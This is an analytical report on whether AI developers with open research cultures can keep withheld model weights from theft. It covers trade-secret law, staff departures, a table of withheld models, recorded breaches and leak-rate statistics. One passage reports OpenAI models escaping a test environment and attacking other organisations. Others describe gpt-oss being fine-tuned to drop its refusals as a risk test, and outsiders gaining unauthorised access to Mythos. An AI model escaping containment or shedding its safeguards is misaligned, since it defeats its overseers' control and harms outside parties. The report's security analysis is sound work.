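Publishing removes much of the reason to copy confidential files. Researchers whose code is public can download it lawfully from their next job, and those with a published paper can use it to prove what they did. The builders of a withheld model can do neither, and they may have expected to show their work when they started. Researchers at an open-leaning organisation are therefore probably less tempted than those elsewhere to copy files from most projects, but more tempted to copy from the withheld one. This is a guess, because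 CERT did not compare employers that publish with employers that do not. A developer could reduce the temptation with little effort by agreeing with each leaver what they may say about the withheld work, and by confirming their part in it to future employers.

### What the law can stop

A non-compete agreement bars an employee from joining a rival for some period after leaving. Fortune (2025) listed strict non-competes among the ways AI companies were trying to keep researchers. In California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, nearly all such agreements are void. The rule dates from 1872, and since 2024 it has applied even to agreements signed in other states. English courts will enforce a non-compete of reasonable length, so a company can use one for its staff in London but not in San Francisco.

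Californian employers therefore rely on trade-secret law. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, information qualifies if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and if it is valuable because other people do not generally know it. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* says that the weights of leading models and the private methods used to train them easily meet this test. Published methods do not meet it, so a publish-by-default organisation has given up this protection for most of its methods. If it sues over a method it withheld, it will have to show that it treated that method differently.

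| What a leaver takes | May the new employer use it? | How could the old employer prove a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| General skill and experience | Yes | There is no breach |
| A published method | Yes, unless a patent covers it | There is usually no breach |
| A secret method, remembered | No | With great difficulty, since there may be no record |
| Copied code or documents | No | Logs may show the copying, but seldom the use |
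| Copied weights | No | Logs may show the copying, and a comparison of files could show the use |

The line between skill and a remembered secret is hard to draw. An engineer who has spent six months learning that a training method fails will not try it again at the next company, and a court cannot make the engineer forget it. Some American states let an employer block a move on the ground that the employee would inevitably use its secrets in the new job. California's courts reject this doctrine, known as inevitable disclosure, because it would in effect bring back non-competes. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* traces this rejection to a 2002 decision, and adds that under California law merely possessing a trade secret is not misappropriation. The employer must show that someone improperly acquired, disclosed or used it.

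New employers also have some freedom to ask candidates about their past work. xAI had complained that OpenAI asked Li about his past projects, but Lin called such questions a routine part of hiring. Otherwise, she wrote, employers could face liability whenever they "inquire about a candidate’s past work" (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*).

Proving that a competitor used what was taken is harder still. Beck Reed Riden describes a 2019 case in which WeRide, a developer of self-driving cars, accused a former chief executive of founding a rival on its stolen code. The rival demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after another former employee left WeRide, and WeRide's expert said that nobody could have developed it independently in that time. The rival had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place on the roof. The judge found this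 enough to grant a preliminary injunction. An AI laboratory would struggle to find such clues, because its competitors release better models every few months and even a model's builders cannot fully explain what produced a given ability.

Damages and the threat of prison are useful to a company that withholds a model to protect its profits, but they matter mostly as a deterrent when a company withholds a model because it is dangerous. A court can order a thief to delete the files, as one did with Li, but this works only if nobody else has a copy by then.

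### Why secrets about methods wear out

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is the best-known advocate of the view that technical secrets in AI do not last. On this view, researchers take their ideas with them when they change companies, so a laboratory that refuses to publish gains a short lead and misses the improvements that outsiders would have made. LeCun's own career is an example. After leaving Meta, he raised $1 billion for a new company in Paris, AMI Labs, and drew its founding team almost entirely from Meta's research organisation, according to The Next Web (2026).

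The figures on job changes support the first half of his argument. Even ten people may be too many to keep a method from competitors for much more than a year. Some people also return to a laboratory they left, and they then know how two laboratories work. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) cites a report in The Information that Lilian Weng, who had left OpenAI and co-founded Thinking Machines, was rejoining OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

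Keeping a method secret can still be worthwhile. Zuckerberg, who employed LeCun for twelve years, now values even a two-month lead highly. What a departing researcher knows also goes out of date. At the pace of progress measured up to 2023, a rival using year-old methods would need nearly three times as much computing power to match the researcher's former laboratory. The trading firms that Aschenbrenner described keep their advantage even though their staff can leave, but those staff tend to work under long, well-paid non-competes, which a Californian laboratory cannot impose.

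LeCun's argument is about ideas, which employees can remember when they leave. No one can memorize 816 billion weights, so a departing employee would have to copy the files, and few employees need to be able to do that. Neither Ding nor Li is known to have taken weights, although weights would have been at least as useful to a competitor as most of what was taken. That is what one would expect if documents and code were much easier to take. But two cases cannot show that weights are safe, since a successful thief might never have appeared in court.

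Job changes can still put the weights at some risk. Departing staff may know where the files are, which passwords people share and which flaws remain unrepaired. The developer can deal with this by closing accounts promptly and repairing the flaws. New arrivals also pose a risk, because security staff have had little time to get to know them. Zeki found that Anthropic's research and engineering staff had grown by about 152% a year since 2022. At that rate, at least 60% of them at any time have been there for less than a year. The risk is smaller if fewer of these new staff can read the weights.

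Job changes, then, mainly threaten a developer's lead in knowing how to build the model. If the developer withheld the model for commercial reasons, that lead may be most of what it wanted to protect. If it withheld the model as too dangerous, its own copy can stay secure while a former employee helps another company build an equivalent, which that company may release. Such a developer should assume that the method will spread within a year or two. Compartmentalisation can delay this, especially where the dangerous ability depends on a particular trick and not just on more computing power.

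## Which open-leaning organisations have kept a model closed?

Organisations that publish most of their work have withheld models many times since 2019. Nobody has publicly reported a leak of the weights of any model in this table. The last column gives the first comparable model that outsiders could download, though in several rows it is a matter of judgement which model counts as comparable.

| Organisation | Withheld model | Stated reason | Dates withheld | Who had access | Known leak of weights | Substitute |
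|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-2, largest version (text) | Malicious use | February to November 2019 | Staff; a few research partners | None | A copy by two Brown University graduates, August 2019 |
| Google and DeepMind | LaMDA, Gopher, Chinchilla, PaLM (text) | For LaMDA, harmful or false answers; less clear for the others | From May 2021 | Staff; later, users of some online services | None | LLaMA, February 2023 |
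| Google | Imagen, Parti (images) | Misuse; offensive training data | From May 2022 | Staff; later, limited public use of Imagen | None | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 |
| Meta | Voicebox (speech) | Misuse | From June 2023 | Staff | None | F5-TTS, October 2024 |
| Meta | Llama 2 34B (text) | Too little time for safety testing | From July 2023 | Staff | None | Yi-34B, from the Chinese start-up 01.AI, November 2023 |
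| Microsoft | VALL-E 2 (speech) | Impersonation | From June 2024 | Staff | None | F5-TTS, October 2024 |
| Meta | Movie Gen (video) | Too slow and expensive to run | From October 2024 | Staff; a few film-makers | None | Tencent's HunyuanVideo, December 2024 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth (text and images) | Still in training | From April 2025 | Staff | None | Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, July 2025 |
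| OpenAI | Versions of gpt-oss trained for misuse (text) | Made only for risk tests | From August 2025 | Staff | None | None known, but the ordinary gpt-oss is public |
| Meta | Muse Spark (text and images) | None specific; Meta hoped to open later versions | April to October 2026 | Staff; the public through Meta's services | None | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
| Meta | Muse Wonder (text and images) | Safety and performance | From October 2026 | Staff; customers through Meta's services | None | None known |

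The table leaves out LLaMA and Mistral's leaked model because their developers had sent the files to outsiders. OpenAI shared GPT-2's weights with a few partners while withholding the model from the public, but no other developer in the table is known to have done this.

Meta offers the easiest comparison because it shared one model with outside researchers and kept others in-house. LLaMA's weights leaked within a week of Meta starting to send them to researchers in February 2023. Meta announced Voicebox that June without releasing it and held back Llama 2 34B in July, and neither model's weights have appeared online. Meta's research culture can't have changed much in five months, so sharing the weights with outsiders explains the difference better than the culture does. However, far more people wanted LLaMA, and that may have mattered as much.

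### GPT-2 and the $50,000 copy

OpenAI was a laboratory of about a hundred people when it announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It published most of its research, although it had warned in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. OpenAI said it would withhold the full 1.5-billion-parameter model because people might use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse in bulk, but it published a paper on the model and released a 124-million-parameter version.

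This began what OpenAI called a staged release. A version with 355 million parameters followed in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model on 5 November. Between stages, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and worked with outside researchers. A group at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of news articles written by the models. The 355-million version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91, so by August the public already had nearly all of the ability that had worried OpenAI.

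Two days after the August release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, published their own model with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI had kept its training text private, but its paper explained that the text came from web pages linked on the discussion site Reddit, where each link had received at least three votes of approval. Gokaslan and Cohen used the same method and collected about 8 million documents, almost exactly as many as OpenAI. They adapted training code from another laboratory's public model and put the computing cost at around $50,000, which they covered with free credits from Google. Their copy scored about as well as the original on most of their tests. In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a slightly larger language model, so by November OpenAI's model offered little that was not already public.

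OpenAI said in August that it had talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had yet published the full-size version. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he would release his copy, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. His copy later proved much weaker than the original. This is some evidence that researchers with open habits can hold back when somebody gives them a reason. But a single group can make the model public by releasing its copy. If six groups each independently have an 80% chance of holding back, the chance that all six do is 0.8⁶, or 26%.

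We can infer little about OpenAI's security from this. At four bytes per parameter, the full model took up 6 gigabytes, which would fit on a cheap memory stick or cross a gigabit connection in under a minute, so its size did not make it hard to steal. OpenAI never described who could read the file. The most likely explanation for there being no known theft is that the file was not worth stealing, since a capable thief could have built a similar model for $50,000 and anyone else could have waited nine months for the release.

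### Imagen was small and people wanted it

Google had long released language models such as BERT and T5, but in 2021 and 2022 it and its sister laboratory DeepMind did not release the weights of their best models. Some of these were very awkward to steal because of their size. PaLM had 540 billion parameters, or about 1.1 terabytes at two bytes each, and a thief would have needed a rack of expensive chips to run it.

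In May 2022 Google announced Imagen, a model that turned written descriptions into pictures. The part that read the description was a version of T5 that anyone could already download. Google withheld the rest because of possible misuse, and because the training data included pornography and racist material. The withheld parts, which drew the picture, had only about 3 billion parameters in total, or 6 gigabytes, and a good home computer could probably have run the model. The 4chan users who passed Stable Diffusion around that August would surely have wanted Imagen too.

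Imagen is better evidence that ordinary controls work than any of the giant models. It was small and desirable, and thousands of engineers worked for the company that held it, yet it did not leak. But it was uniquely desirable for only three months, until Stability AI published Stable Diffusion. Google's paper on Imagen may have helped to shorten that period. Stable Diffusion's developers likened their use of a fixed, ready-made text encoder to Imagen's. In April 2023 a team at Stability AI released DeepFloyd IF, which followed Imagen's design closely and scored slightly better than Imagen on a standard measure of how far generated pictures differ from real photographs (6.66 against 7.27, where lower is better).

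Google did suffer a leak involving LaMDA, though not of the model's weights. Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had been testing LaMDA for hateful language, came to believe that it was sentient. In June 2022 he published an edited transcript of his conversations with it, and he said he had also given documents to a US senator's office. Google suspended and then fired him for breaking its confidentiality rules. An open laboratory might worry about an employee like Lemoine, who had access to a withheld model and a moral objection to how his company treated it. He may not have been able to reach the weights, as his job only required him to talk to the model. He also had no obvious use for them, since they would not have supported his argument as the transcript did.

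### Rows that prove little

Meta held back Llama 2 34B in July 2023, saying it had not had time to test the model's safety properly, but released both smaller versions and a stronger one with 70 billion parameters. Five weeks later it released Code Llama, which included a 34-billion-parameter model made by training the withheld one further on computer code. Llama 2 34B itself stayed closed, but there was little reason to steal it when these related models were free to download.

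Behemoth was more useful in April 2025 than it was later, at least for teaching smaller models, which is how Meta had used it. Within three months, anyone could download a rival, Moonshot's Kimi K2. By the two companies' own figures, Kimi K2 scored 75.1% on a test of graduate-level science questions, against 73.7% for Behemoth, and 97.4% on a set of mathematics problems, against 95.0%. Behemoth's nearly two trillion parameters would also have filled about 2 terabytes at one byte each, which a rival laboratory could have handled but hardly anyone else could.

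Meta withheld Movie Gen, which makes short videos with sound, mostly because it was too slow and expensive to offer as a product. The same drawbacks would have put off most thieves. Public substitutes for the two speech models took longer to appear, 16 months for Meta's Voicebox and four for Microsoft's VALL-E 2. Criminals might have wanted either model, because impersonation is profitable. Neither company has explained how it guards these models.

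### OpenAI trains gpt-oss to do harm

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models under the name gpt-oss. It had kept its best models closed for years, so it counts as open-leaning only in its open-weight work. Before the release, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to estimate the most harm someone could do with the larger model after downloading it.

OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, then tried to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, it used reinforcement learning on tasks related to making biological threats and gave the model a web browser. For hacking, it had the model practise on capture-the-flag contests, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. The resulting models still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "high"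 level of danger in both fields. The biology version was at most slightly ahead of other open-weight models. OpenAI released the ordinary gpt-oss and kept the harmful versions closed.

The harmful versions would be fairly easy to copy. The larger gpt-oss takes up about 61 gigabytes in the compressed form that OpenAI published, which would take about eight minutes to transfer over a gigabit connection, and it runs on one data-centre chip. The harmful versions were less tempting to steal because a state or a skilled criminal group could retrain the public model in much the same way. A stolen copy would save months of work for somebody without those skills, but such people are also the least able to steal it. Deleting the files after the tests would have been the surest protection, but OpenAI has not said whether it did so or how many staff could copy them.

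### Meta closes its best model

Until 2026 Meta's withheld models were specialised, unfinished or overshadowed by something it had released. That changed on 8 April, when it launched Muse Spark, the first model from its rebuilt AI unit, without publishing the weights. According to The Next Web's *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (2026), Meta hoped to open later versions. The outlet itself believed Meta had closed the model to keep its technical advances from rivals while it caught up.

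Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published on 28 April, concluded that without safeguards the model belonged in the company's "high risk" category for chemical and biological weapons. Meta's staff could not rule out that it would substantially help someone carry out one of the attacks Meta had listed in advance. With safeguards, they rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower. Some safeguards are refusals the model learned in training. Others run on Meta's servers, including a system that looks for worrying patterns in a user's requests over a long period.

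OpenAI had tested what would happen if someone retrained gpt-oss to do harm. Meta did not run this test on Muse Spark, explaining that it assumed users would not have the weights. That is reasonable for a closed model, but the lower rating held only as long as nobody stole the weights. A thief could have run the model without the server safeguards and tried to train away its refusals. Meta had also made a version without safety training for its own tests, and a thief who took that version would not have needed to remove the refusals.

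It is less clear how much extra danger the theft would have brought. Meta also ran its tests of the hardest steps in making and using such weapons on three unnamed open-weight models. One scored 56.3 on the biological tests, above Muse Spark's 50.0, and tied with it at 92.0 on the practical side of carrying out an attack. Muse Spark led on the chemical tests, by 66.7 to 53.3. The other two open models did much worse, though their scores of zero in chemistry may reflect refusals rather than ignorance. If these tests measure the right things, someone planning such an attack in April 2026 could already download a model nearly as useful as Muse Spark.

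Meta also described how it protects the weights, which few developers in the table have done for a particular model. It keeps a central inventory of where the weights are, gives each checkpoint a sensitivity score, and adds controls as the score rises. It limits who can read or change the files, and a central team watches for theft. It also searches for copies missing from the inventory, presumably because it expects the inventory to be incomplete. These sensible measures address the worry about checkpoints piling up unnoticed. But the description is about half a page long and doesn't include the number of people who can read the weights or results from an outside attempt to break in, so readers can't tell whether Meta would have stopped a serious attacker or whether one ever tried.

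On 10 August, Meta announced that it planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, by then its most advanced model on the market, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). Muse Spark 1.3 followed at the start of September. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that Meta had not decided whether to publish that version's weights but still planned to release those of 1.2.

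Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, thinks it is very probably version 1.2 with more safety training. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) says that training lowered the model's score by one point on a widely used index of ability. The model also ranked behind Kimi K3, which was released on 16 July. If Lambert is right, anyone who stole version 1.2 in September got a model that Meta gave away in October and that was already weaker than one they could have downloaded in July.

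Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) said that the model had met the release thresholds in the company's risk framework. It did not say whether Meta had tried to train the safeguards away, which is the obvious check once the files are public and the server safeguards no longer apply. Meta referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised a full report later.

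Size is becoming a weaker defence, because a thief still has to get a model's files out but no longer needs a data centre to use them. According to the same announcement, Meta demonstrated Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. The model uses only 42 billion parameters for each token, so at one byte per parameter, a machine that reads 1.2 terabytes a second could produce at most about 28 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read.

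### Muse Wonder is the harder test

Three days before that release, Meta launched two stronger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) says developers can use Wonder through Meta's API and its coding tool, while only subscribers to the coding tool can use Wonder Full. Constantin (2026) noted in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that, on launch day, the company had not said whether it would publish the weights.

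By 16 October Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had said that the company would not usually open its very best models but would continue to release good ones. Sina's *Meta首席AI官汪滔：不会开源最强模型，但会继续发布优秀开源模型* (2026) gives his reasons as capability and *anquan*, which is Chinese for either safety or security. Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (21 October 2026) gives them as "security and performance", and reports that Meta wanted to keep Wonder proprietary. Meta does not seem to have released Wonder's weights since.

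Wonder's model card gives a reason to take the safety explanation seriously. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Meta could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, reaches the high-risk threshold for chemical and biological misuse. With safeguards, Meta rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower. Its findings for the first Muse Spark were much the same, so they can't by themselves explain why Meta opened a version of Spark and not Wonder. Commercial value probably explains more, since Lambert ranks Wonder on standard tests behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and about level with the leading models from OpenAI and Google.

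Wonder is the most valuable model in the table, and the first that thieves have few reasons to ignore. It has no public equivalent, Meta has set no release date, and a foreign laboratory would gain a great deal from the weights. If the weights are still secure in two years, Meta's controls will deserve some of the credit, but by early December 2026 those controls had faced this kind of interest for less than eight weeks.

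### What ten clean records can prove

Leave out Wonder as too recent, and the table has ten rows and no known leak. Suppose that every withheld model has the same chance p of leaking publicly, and that what happens to one has no bearing on the others. The chance that all ten stay secure is (1 − p)¹⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a record this clean would be a one-in-twenty fluke:

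(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

The record is therefore compatible with a leak rate of up to about 26%. If the true rate were 10%, there would still be a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of ten clean cases, so the table would be unsurprising even if leaks were fairly common. Lowering the bound to 5% would take 59 clean cases.

Even the 26% upper bound is too optimistic, partly because of how the table was compiled. It lists models that developers kept closed, and a model that leaks tends to end up on a list of leaks instead. LLaMA belongs in the table if sending a file to 4,000 researchers counts as withholding it. Including it gives one leak in eleven cases and raises the upper bound to 36%.

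The calculation also covers only leaks that became public, not thefts that the developer missed or did not disclose. If outsiders learn of one theft in four, the chance that they would hear of none after all ten models were stolen is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. By the usual 5% standard, the lack of reported thefts could not rule out that every model in the table had been stolen. That is very unlikely, but for other reasons, such as that few thieves would have wanted Llama 2 34B.

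The ten cases are also not independent. Five come from Meta, two from OpenAI, two from Google and its sister laboratory, and one from Microsoft. Models at the same company may share storage, administrators and a security team, so a single flaw or good decision could affect the security of several models. If each company counts as one case, there are four, and the bound becomes 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or 53%. Even these four may not be fully independent, because the companies buy software from some of the same suppliers and hire one another's staff.

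The time each model went without leaking also matters, but only until a substitute arrived, because a model that nobody wants can go unstolen for years even if its security is poor. From announcement to substitute, that time was 6 months for GPT-2, 21 for Google's language models, 3 for its image models, 16 for Voicebox, 4 each for Llama 2 34B and VALL-E 2, 2 for Movie Gen, and 3 each for Behemoth and Muse Spark. The gpt-oss test versions add nothing if the public weights were a good enough starting point for anyone able to steal them. The total is 62 months, or about 5.2 years. With a constant yearly leak rate r, the chance of no leak in that time is e^(−5.2r), which falls to 5% when r is about 0.58. That rate means a 44% chance of losing a desirable model in any one year. Keeping Muse Wonder secure for two years, with no substitute available, would add more to this evidence than Google's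 language models did.

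## Do closed developers keep models more secure?

If an open culture makes withheld models easier to steal, developers that release little should have a better record. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their main models closed and say little about how they build them, yet outsiders have obtained their secrets several times. The table lists their best-known breaches and one at Microsoft, which is only partly closed because it releases its small Phi models. It leaves out the cases of Ding and Li, the employees accused of copying documents and code from Google and xAI.

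| Developer | Date | What outsiders obtained | Were weights involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Early 2023 | Details of its technology, from a staff discussion forum | No, according to two people familiar with the incident |
| Microsoft | From November 2023 | Staff email, then some source code | None reported |
| Anthropic | February 2025 and March 2026 | Source code of its coding tool, Claude Code | No |
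| Anthropic | March 2026 | About 3,000 files, including a draft announcement of Mythos | None reported |
| Anthropic | April 2026 | Use of Mythos Preview | None reported |

### How outsiders got in

A hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. According to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint from The New York Times, the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken nothing belonging to customers or partners, and believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The public found out about 15 months after the staff did, and only because two people talked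 to reporters.

Microsoft disclosed in January 2024 that Russian hackers had been in its corporate email since late November. They had guessed the password of an old test account and used it to reach the mailboxes of senior executives and of security and legal staff. Microsoft said in January that it had no evidence that they had reached its AI systems, but in March it added that they had used information from the emails to get into some of its source code. In a separate break-in in 2023, Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of Microsoft customers, including US officials.

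Anthropic caused two of its own leaks. In March 2026 it left close to 3,000 files where anyone could read them. Days later it put about 500,000 lines of Claude Code's source code on a public software download site. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company seems to have uploaded the original code along with the finished program, and that Anthropic blamed human error. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) says the leak also exposed unreleased features and internal data on how Anthropic's models performed. The leaked code did not include the models' weights, but Roy Paz, a researcher at LayerX Security, told Nolan that it might still help a skilled attacker understand how the models are built and get round their safeguards.

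The Mythos incident came closest to a withheld model. One member of the group that gained access was a contractor for Anthropic. The group guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. Fortune, citing Bloomberg, reported in late April that the group had used Mythos continuously since its release, still had access, and had not used it for cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* adds that the breach may have exposed other Anthropic models. Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* reports that Anthropic said it had no evidence that the incident went beyond the supplier's system. Both accounts could be right if several models could be reached through that system.

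A leak of routine information about how a company organises its systems can help outsiders reach a model it has withheld. In this case, they gained access that Anthropic could revoke, and nobody has reported that they copied the model.

A habit of publishing research does not explain any of these breaches. The Claude Code leak happened during a release, but any company that sends out software updates runs that risk. The OpenAI forum is harder to separate from research culture, because employees used it to discuss the company's newest methods with one another, a habit that critics associate with open research cultures. A company can stop publishing and still share nearly everything internally, so whether a developer is closed to outsiders is a poor guide to how many of its staff could betray it.

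### Meta scores zero on weight security

In 2023 fifteen AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them the next year. One was to protect the weights of unreleased models. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether the sixteen companies had kept these commitments. They divided the commitment on weights into three yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The table gives the results for the six companies that scored highest across all the commitments.

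| Company | Secure handling of weights | Programme to detect insider threats | Access limited to staff who need it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | 2 of 3 |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | 1 of 3 |
| Google | No | No | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| Meta | No | No | No | 0 of 3 |

Anthropic was the only company to earn the point for insider threats by describing such a programme.

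None of the other ten companies published enough to earn a point. The average score was 17%, or 23% if Palantir automatically gets full marks because it does not build leading models. Meta did much better on the other commitments and tied with Amazon overall, at 67%.

Wang and colleagues scored what companies disclosed, not how secure they were, and they acknowledge that a company may keep quiet about its defences for security reasons. The score of zero for the most open of the six companies is therefore weaker evidence for the cultural explanation than it seems. A single sentence in a company's disclosures could also decide whether it got a point. Anthropic missed the point for limiting access because its policy discussed tools for managing access without specifically mentioning weights. Meta had said it intended to detect insider threats but had offered no evidence that it was doing so.

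The choice of model also lowered Meta's score. Wang and colleagues judged each company on its flagship, which for Meta was Llama 3.3. Anyone could download that model, so Meta had little reason to describe how it guarded the files. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Microsoft earned two points although its flagship, Phi-4, is also open-weight. Some closed developers did no better than Meta. Inflection, which made the Pi chatbot, said it restricted access to data and code but did not mention weights, and Adobe published nothing relevant about the weights of its image models.

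In April 2026, Meta published a half-page description of how it protects Muse Spark, which would probably earn the company at least two of the three points today. Meta's security may have improved since 2024, but its score would have risen even if it had only written down what it was already doing. OpenAI's score, by contrast, may overstate its security. It earned a point for a system that controls access to its weights, but a former researcher told Gladstone AI of a flaw that he believed would have let any employee copy them.

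A test of disclosure did not favour Meta, even though the company publishes by habit. Its researchers wrote freely about training methods, but the company said almost nothing about security, so a publishing culture evidently does not extend to everything a company does.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, also found that security varied across the industry. Some developers had committed to protecting weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public commitment. It warned that existing security might not stop sophisticated attackers. It reported no known case, as of December 2025, of a confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks are consistent with this, because people who had received the files passed them on. Gladstone's anonymous sources may still be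 right about thefts that nobody has confirmed.

### Moving too fast to be secure

Many of the people who complain about security at AI companies blame competition. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders could not sacrifice velocity for security, and that speed mattered more to them than being secure "even from our greatest national adversaries". AsiaOne reports that some OpenAI employees who had complained to executives and the board came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

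OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, replied that the company is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. She said its recent actions showed that the security programme was working. One of AsiaOne's sources said OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. The move suggests that OpenAI took the problem seriously by then, but also that it had a lot of catching up to do.

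The most specific evidence for this explanation comes from The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Two employees warned top executives about security months before OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked other organisations. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. They had the power to fix the weakness and apparently gave the release date as their reason for not waiting. But the weakness concerned keeping a model contained, and it doesn't follow that the same executives would have left the weights exposed to thieves.

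Speed can weaken security because hurried people make more mistakes and because a company that releases more often has more chances to make one. Suppose each software update has a 1-in-500 chance of including a file that should have stayed private. A company that makes 12 updates a year has about a 2% chance of a leak that year. With 250 updates, the chance is about 39%, even if its staff are just as careful each time.

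OpenAI's own history offers a rough test of the two explanations. The company became much more secretive, and in March 2023 it announced GPT-4 without revealing the model's size or training method. If a habit of publishing had been the main cause of its weak security, staff complaints should have become rarer as the habit faded, but they continued for years. The cultural explanation could still hold if OpenAI kept the internal habits of its more open days, such as a shared code repository, long after it stopped publishing. That is plausible, but the problem would then be internal access, which a company can restrict while still publishing papers.

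A developer can also be both hurried and open, as Meta was when it rushed LLaMA out to thousands of researchers. Competition pushes companies towards secrecy but also tempts them to neglect security, so a company could publish less every year without making its models any harder to steal.

Some weaknesses have little to do with either explanation and would affect even a patient, secretive company. Gekker and colleagues point out that AI companies face threats from states that no company can counter alone, and that some defences cost more than a company can justify commercially. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers also lack the classified intelligence that governments hold about attackers.

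### Too few thefts to compare

Neither open-leaning nor closed developers have a publicly confirmed theft of weights from their own systems. Comparing zero with zero cannot show which group is safer, and waiting for more cases would take a very long time. Suppose thieves steal weights from an open-leaning developer once every ten years on average, and from a closed one once every twenty. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% standard, a researcher would need roughly

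7.84 × (0.10 + 0.05) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 470

developer-years of records in each group, where 7.84 follows from the two percentages chosen. With five developers in each group, that would take 94 years. It would take longer still if some thefts never came to light.

Thieves also have more to gain from closed models, because these are on average more capable than open-weight ones and cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. OpenAI and Anthropic could have better security than Meta and still suffer more break-ins. The value of a target also changes over time. According to The Star, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said in June 2024 that the company's latest technology would probably not do great harm if someone else owned it. Less than two years later, the company thought Mythos too dangerous to sell generally. A company's record from 2023 is therefore weak evidence of how well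 it would withstand the attackers it attracts now.

Closed developers also have more secrets to lose. When Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source code, the leak made headlines. OpenAI had already released the code of Codex CLI, its comparable tool, so the same mistake there would have exposed very little. A count of leaks will make an open developer look better simply because it has already published much of what a closed one could leak.

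Companies also differ in their reasons to look for a theft and to admit it. A developer that releases most of its models has less reason to pay for systems that detect copying. One that sells access to a closed model has strong reason to detect a theft but may lose customers and investors by announcing it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both been planning to sell shares to the public, so they have more to lose from an embarrassing disclosure. Since December 2023, companies listed on US stock exchanges have had to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. That rule covers Microsoft, Google and Meta. It did not exist when the hacker got into OpenAI's messages, and it would not have applied to OpenAI anyway because the company was privately owned.

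Differences like these can easily reverse a comparison. If each group suffered ten break-ins, and outsiders heard about five at the open-leaning developers and two at the closed ones, the open-leaning group would look two and a half times as insecure. The bias could also make closed developers look less secure, because reporters watch OpenAI and Anthropic more closely than almost any other AI company.

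Better records would help more than waiting for thefts. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked trusted systems for sharing incident reports and threat intelligence second among AI security needs for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Such a system could record attacks that got partway, which are probably much more common than successful thefts. If they were ten times as common, and their rates differed between the groups in the same proportion as thefts, five developers in each group could supply enough evidence in a little over nine years.

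## What do the US nuclear weapons laboratories show?

The public record of break-ins at AI developers covers only a few years, but the US nuclear weapons laboratories have a much longer one. In 1949 the government's departing director of nuclear security told a congressional committee that he lacked confidence in the security programme, and auditors and outside panels have written critical reports ever since. Los Alamos and Livermore design warheads, and Sandia develops many of the other parts. Their scientists trained in open research, work with universities and receive thousands of foreign visitors a year, but they also have to keep weapon designs secret. If people with open habits cannot keep secrets, the laboratories' record should show it.

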